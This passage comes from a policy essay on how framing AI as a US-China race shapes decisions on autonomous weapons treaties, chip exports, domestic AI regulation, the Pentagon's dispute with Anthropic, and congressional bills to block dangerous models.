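Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept any negotiations. His government is using increasingly autonomous drones in Ukraine, so it has a reason to avoid new rules. Løvold also blames the United States, whose diplomats joined Russia in weakening an expert report in September and then the conference text. American governments have long held that existing law is enough.

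Bessent had described the understanding on human involvement only hours before the final drafts appeared. The US government was welcoming an oral promise while its diplomats in Geneva helped weaken a text that might have led to a written one. One explanation is that Washington can interpret an oral promise for itself, whereas other states could dispute the meaning of a protocol.

China's position lies between those of Russia and the pro-treaty majority. For years it has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defines them as weapons that, among other things, kill indiscriminately and cannot be stopped once launched. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up little under the ban, which would not affect most military AI.

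Sada El-Balad, an Egyptian news site, reports that China and the Netherlands also issued a joint statement in November supporting international rules for military AI and a role for the United Nations. In it, they promised to stay in close contact on export controls, an important issue for Beijing because Chinese chipmakers cannot freely buy ASML's machines from the Netherlands.

Under the final decision, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted such a treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiations immediately. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who warned of a "suicide race",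 called it "an empty agreement" that would prolong the discussions for years.

The Red Cross also pointed to a resolution that 163 states had supported in October in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The resolution called for negotiations on an instrument. The vote shows that most states want rules, but Assembly resolutions on such matters aren't binding, and a few states own most of the advanced weapons. The United States and Russia had both voted against a similar resolution in 2025.

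Løvold concludes that states wanting a treaty will have to negotiate it in another forum, where no single government can block it. Campaigners did this to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties have more than 100 members, but the United States, China and Russia joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might change what smaller armies buy and make the weapons less respectable, but it would not directly restrain those three countries.

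### Symbols and groundwork

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours such agreements, welcomed the sentence about nuclear war but said, "We need much more than rhetoric." He has good reason for doubt, because no country has cancelled or delayed a weapon or admitted an inspector as a result of these agreements. The understanding on military AI is based on a television interview, without the written rules and annual meetings that came with the 1972 naval agreement.

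Others see value in small steps. Analysts told CBS News in September that the summit had produced no breakthrough but had set up working groups that might keep disputes from getting worse. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the leaders had reached consensus on a range of issues and their staff should now carry it out. The pace of the talks gives this view some support. In May, Trump and Xi agreed only to talk about AI, and by September their officials had met and agreed on an incident channel. The talks also survived the new chip controls in November, although China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate. Trump and Xi plan to meet a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

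These camps disagree mostly about what will happen in the next year. If the two governments appoint people to run the channel, rehearse using it and sign the military memorandum, the optimists will have been right about the groundwork. The governments could do all this while still competing. If a call again goes unanswered during the first serious incident, Kimball's complaint will look too mild.

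American officials still speak openly of a rivalry with China. When CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could limit military AI with China and still win the race, he said these were two very different things and that America "must stay ahead". Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". He said he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

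Bessent's answer fairly describes mixed-motive competition. Both governments regard themselves as racing, and they have agreed only on things that don't make either lose ground. While China is behind, Trump's slogan makes it difficult to persuade Beijing to accept anything more demanding.

American law could make Bessent's account more credible. In June Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress has passed neither. If it did, Chinese officials could read for themselves which decisions American commanders may leave to AI. Americans would learn less from a similar Chinese law, because China has no independent courts or legislature to enforce it against the Party.

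## How do these assumptions decide which policies count as reasonable?

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on doesn't slow either country down, but most limits on AI would. Officials who see the rivalry as a race tend to ask whether such a limit would let China gain ground, and they may reject it without working out its drawbacks or what it would prevent. It is harder to show that seeing the rivalry as a race causes these rejections, because many of them have other good explanations.

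### How an option disappears

An official considering a rule that AI companies must test each new model for two months before release could weigh the harm that testing would prevent against the drawbacks of the delay. An official who thinks in terms of a race compares the rule with falling behind China instead, so two months looks like a defeat before anybody has estimated the harm. That official will ask the rule's supporters to prove that China would adopt a similar one, but will not ask its opponents to prove that releasing untested models is safe. Nobody can prove what Beijing will do, so the official stops seriously considering the rule, even if it would be worth having whatever Beijing did. In his 1903 memorandum on railways near Persia, W. G. Nicholson similarly never considered the option of neither side building.

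Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race pay more attention to their rival than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

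Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no difference. After a rival had chosen unsafe development, however, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 times as high in their fullest analysis. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was less certain. The researchers found both patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Everyone played the same race, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved if nobody had called the task a race.

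### Threats to survival

Political scientists call part of this process securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of a state, a people or a way of life, and claims that the danger justifies measures outside ordinary politics, such as secrecy or suspending a rule. An audience, such as legislators or voters, has to accept the claim before the speaker can set the usual rules aside.

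Buzan and his co-authors wanted to explain how people come to treat an issue as a matter of survival, without assuming that such threats are imaginary. They thought societies usually do better when they handle problems through open debate.

Vice President JD Vance made a claim of this kind when he warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as Arbel and Tokson recount. Pete Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, which can waive Pentagon requirements, is close to a textbook example of an exceptional measure. The debate about regulating AI companies fits the theory less neatly, because securitization usually gives a government more power and the companies that warn about China mostly want the government to do less.

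### The ban on autonomous weapons

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons for a good reason: nobody could check compliance. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the commissioners also argued that a treaty would deny the United States and its allies the benefit of these weapons in future wars. This argument is easier to criticise, because it compares a world without a ban to one in which only law-abiding countries obey it.

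The commissioners also rejected the broadest ban, which would cover all AI-enabled and autonomous weapons. An article in Just Security discusses a narrower rule that would ban only autonomous weapons that target people directly, and says it has some support among experts who otherwise disagree. Armies could still shoot down missiles and drones automatically. The narrower rule would be just as hard to verify, because compliance would depend on a weapon's software, but the commissioners' argument about lost benefits would be much weaker against it.

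*Human decisions still needed in artificial intelligence for war* (East Asia Forum, 2021) urged Joe Biden to ignore the commission's advice and look for new ways to keep human judgment in war. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control complained that the commission featured "all US tech companies" seeking defence money (The Next Web, 2021). That was an exaggeration, since the commissioners included former officials and academics. Although the commission feared falling behind, it still supported some restraint, including talks with Moscow and Beijing and a shared pledge on nuclear launches.

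### China in campaigns against regulation

Technology companies have cited the rivalry to argue against rules that have little to do with weapons. A 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim traced the practice, and Transformer sets out much of its evidence. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website attacking SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice on the White House's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

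The study has strong evidence about who made the argument, but less about its effects. California's legislature passed SB 1047 anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws had also warned about China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Transformer also has a stake in the debate, since it discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that focuses on catastrophic risks.

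Some opponents of regulation also suggest that people who propose limits are serving Beijing. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the dangers of AI with two Chinese scientists. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that allies of the technology industry criticised him for it, and that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to portray China as a threat. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) even linked Sanders to a Chinese influence campaign. Such accusations are hard to disprove and draw attention away from whether the proposed limits would work.

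These debates also portray China as a country with too many rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, quotes a witness who warned senators that copying China's state-driven regulation would harm the public. But if China regulates heavily, American rules are less likely to help it take the lead. Euronews (2026) reports that Chinese models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, though the reviews do not cover later changes.

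### A wager on speed

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that developing AI a month faster always does more for national security than removing the risk a safety rule addresses. He argues that this belief makes sense only if a fast start brings a lasting lead, rules slow developers appreciably, and the leader gains more security than it loses by rushing.

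He has good evidence that leads in AI don't last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two AI answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap shrank even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing power and its companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. But votes on chatbot answers are weak evidence of how AI performs in cyberattacks or targeting, where a lead of a few months may matter more.

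Abiri also argues that good rules often help innovation, but much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, which may not be a good guide to AI. How much a safety rule slows a country down depends on the kind of rule. If a developer with a six-month lead has to test every model for one month, its lead over a rival's released models falls to five months and stays there, because the developer can work on the next model during testing. A rule that slowed research itself by 10 per cent would set the developer back 3.6 months over three years, and the delay would keep growing. Opponents of regulation often write as if every rule slowed research.

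His security argument is the most persuasive, because a company can hurt its own country by releasing a model too early. GPT-6.2 Astra could break into AISI's simulated network only after AISI switched off the model's safeguards. A company that dropped such safeguards to save time would give criminals and foreign spies the same ability.

Abiri sees similar pressure in China, where regulators in 2023 dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance but kept strict content rules. He concedes that the evidence about the regulators' motives is circumstantial. Transformer describes one way American talk of a race might affect Chinese policy. When the White House published its plan for "global dominance" in AI, a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

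Arbel and Tokson name four options that they think policymakers overlook in a race: cooperation on safety standards, measured pacing of the most advanced development, regulation that encourages useful progress, and international agreements on military AI. They write that none is "conceivable" if the only question is who finishes first. That is too strong, since the Trump administration calls the contest a race and still agreed to the incident channel. Their stronger point is that governments weigh costs against benefits when they regulate medicines, cars and power plants, and that a modest lead in AI is no reason to stop.

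### Chips for and against

Americans have used the race with China to defend opposite policies on chip exports. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that officials' general worry about misuse of advanced AI had by then narrowed to China. In 2025 the Trump administration planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that such sales were "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity to spread American technology around the world.

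The two sides disagreed about what winning would mean. If the winner is whoever builds artificial general intelligence first, it makes sense to deny China chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, thought the United States would win if the world ran on American technology, in which case selling chips helps it win. Each definition suits the business of the companies that favour it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, whereas Nvidia and AMD want Chinese customers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that licensing requirements on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, led to a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the shift towards exports partly to American companies reaching the limit of their profits under controls.

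The idea of an AI race with China can justify both blocking chip sales to China and allowing them, so something else must have decided between the two policies. But supporters of each had to promise an American lead, which seems to have excluded a third option, in which Washington would offer China some chips in return for a limit on military AI that inspectors could check. That deal would promise safety instead of a lead, and hardly anyone in the debate proposes it. Diplomats do have a practical reason to keep chips and military AI separate, because a quarrel over chips could end the AI talks.

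### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers through which a foreign adversary might sabotage American systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the dispute began when Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

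Both sides appealed to American security. Amodei's limits are meant to keep well-armed democracies from becoming repressive. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a danger to the forces using them. That worry is reasonable, because no commander wants a supplier able to change the software during a battle. But the Pentagon could have dealt with it by buying from another company, and the designation went further by treating Anthropic as a threat.

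Hegseth had already ordered that new AI contracts permit "any lawful use", so officials would have seen a supplier's request for limits as an obstacle whatever its merits. Fear of China can't fully explain that reaction, because a promise not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans would not have slowed any weapon aimed at Chinese forces.

Courts have disagreed about whether the designations are lawful. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. In the terms of securitization theory, the government's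 claim persuaded some of its audience, and judges could still examine the exceptional measure.

### Does the race story cause the policies?

In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of writing about AI: competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition was the most common. But journalists may have been reporting a competition that existed, and a count of articles can't show that the coverage changed anyone's mind.

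An American survey experiment from 2018 tested messages about the race directly. The researchers told all respondents that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- a national security official urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China;
- Elon Musk warning that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
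- Stephen Hawking giving a similar warning and appealing to common humanity.

The respondents then judged two statements. One supported more investment in military AI even if it worsened the race, and the other supported cooperation with China even if it meant losing some American advantages. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that only Musk's warning made much difference, reducing agreement with the investment statement by 27 per cent. The appeal to stay ahead of China barely changed opinions.

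Everyone in the experiment had already read that a race was beginning, so the result shows only that a further patriotic message added little, not that talk of a race has little effect. Musk's warning worked while Hawking's similar one did not, so the messenger or the exact wording may have mattered more than the argument.

*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes an experiment closer to the theory of securitization. The researchers reminded randomly chosen Chinese internet users of the technology rivalry with the United States, which made them more willing to share personal data. They gave up some privacy because they were thinking about a national contest, much as Buzan and his co-authors would expect. Neither experiment tested officials, who make the decisions.

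A real threat could explain some of the same policies without framing. China's armed forces are buying AI for targeting and cyber operations, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of copying its models on a large scale. The threat is a good explanation for American spending on drones and drone defences, but a poor one for looser copyright rules or a ban on state AI laws, which would do little to protect ships from missiles.

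Industry money better explains why the argument came up in those debates. But money doesn't reliably win elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's groups did poorly in the November midterm elections while groups favouring safety did well.

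Voters' preferences only partly match the policies. Most Americans think leadership in AI is important, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats called it important for the country to be the AI leader. Yet Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters polled in April preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, although most voters in an earlier poll had wanted the United States to keep its lead.

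The wording of poll questions about AI policy matters. TIME reported a 2024 poll in which 50 per cent of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI, while 23 per cent wanted to build it as fast as possible. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, commissioned the poll, and the first option assumed that Washington could stop every other country. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a more careful method, a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between policy packages with randomly varied features. Respondents in seven countries, including the United States and China, strongly supported regulating AI and generally put safety ahead of innovation.

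Biden's policy is the clearest sign that belief in a race does not have to lead to deregulation. Abiri quotes his farewell address, in which he warned that AI needed safeguards and insisted that America, not China, must lead its development. Biden had ordered AI companies to report on safety, and Trump revoked the order, citing the same need for American leadership. Republicans' long-standing dislike of regulation probably explains more of that difference than anything about China does. Belief in a race seems to mainly affect what people must prove before others take their proposals seriously.

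### Proposals to block models

By late 2026, members of Congress were proposing measures that few politicians would have supported a year or two earlier. None of the measures in this table is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the first three, and Reason's article on the Sanders bill (2026) describes the last.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
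| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | A ban on superintelligence and systems with certain precursor traits, and a pause in advanced development |

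The proposals place the burden of proof differently. Under Schiff's bill, a company could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that a bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. If the government has to prove danger in advance, it will seldom be able to block a model.

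These bills are evidence against the idea that talk of a race makes restraint unthinkable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that even the Trump administration was considering oversight of new models by May 2026. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start.

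All four proposals mainly target companies that build advanced models, and none would stop the Pentagon from buying drone swarms. The old assumptions have more support on weapons. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected to how the White House wanted to pay for drones, not to buying them.

### What caution can hide

People who favour restraint can also overlook its drawbacks when comparing policies. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Western governments' focus on risk creates a "negative mandate" that makes constraints on AI look legitimate, and that institutions need predictability more than hesitation. Like Vance's warning about enslavement, Max Tegmark's phrase "suicide race" and Sanders's description of AI as a "national emergency" are claims about survival that can justify exceptional measures. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that the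 Sanders bill would criminalise AI that people already use. People who treat extinction as the only alternative to a ban may never ask whether a milder rule would be enough.

Restrictions on military AI may lead to deaths that a faster system would have prevented, and these deaths are easy to overlook. Suppose 50 drones fly at a ship at 100 kilometres an hour, and the crew detects them 5 kilometres away, leaving three minutes to respond. If a rule requires an officer to approve each shot, and each approval takes five seconds, the officer can approve 36 shots. Even if every shot hits, 14 drones reach the ship.

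A supporter of the rule might still accept that risk, because software that fires without approval could shoot down an airliner or start a war, but should also consider the ship's crew. The crew is easy to overlook because an accident caused by autonomous software would lead to an inquiry, while people would probably blame the enemy for the loss of a ship without such software. The narrower ban on weapons that target people would avoid most of the danger to the crew, because the ship's defences would be firing at drones.
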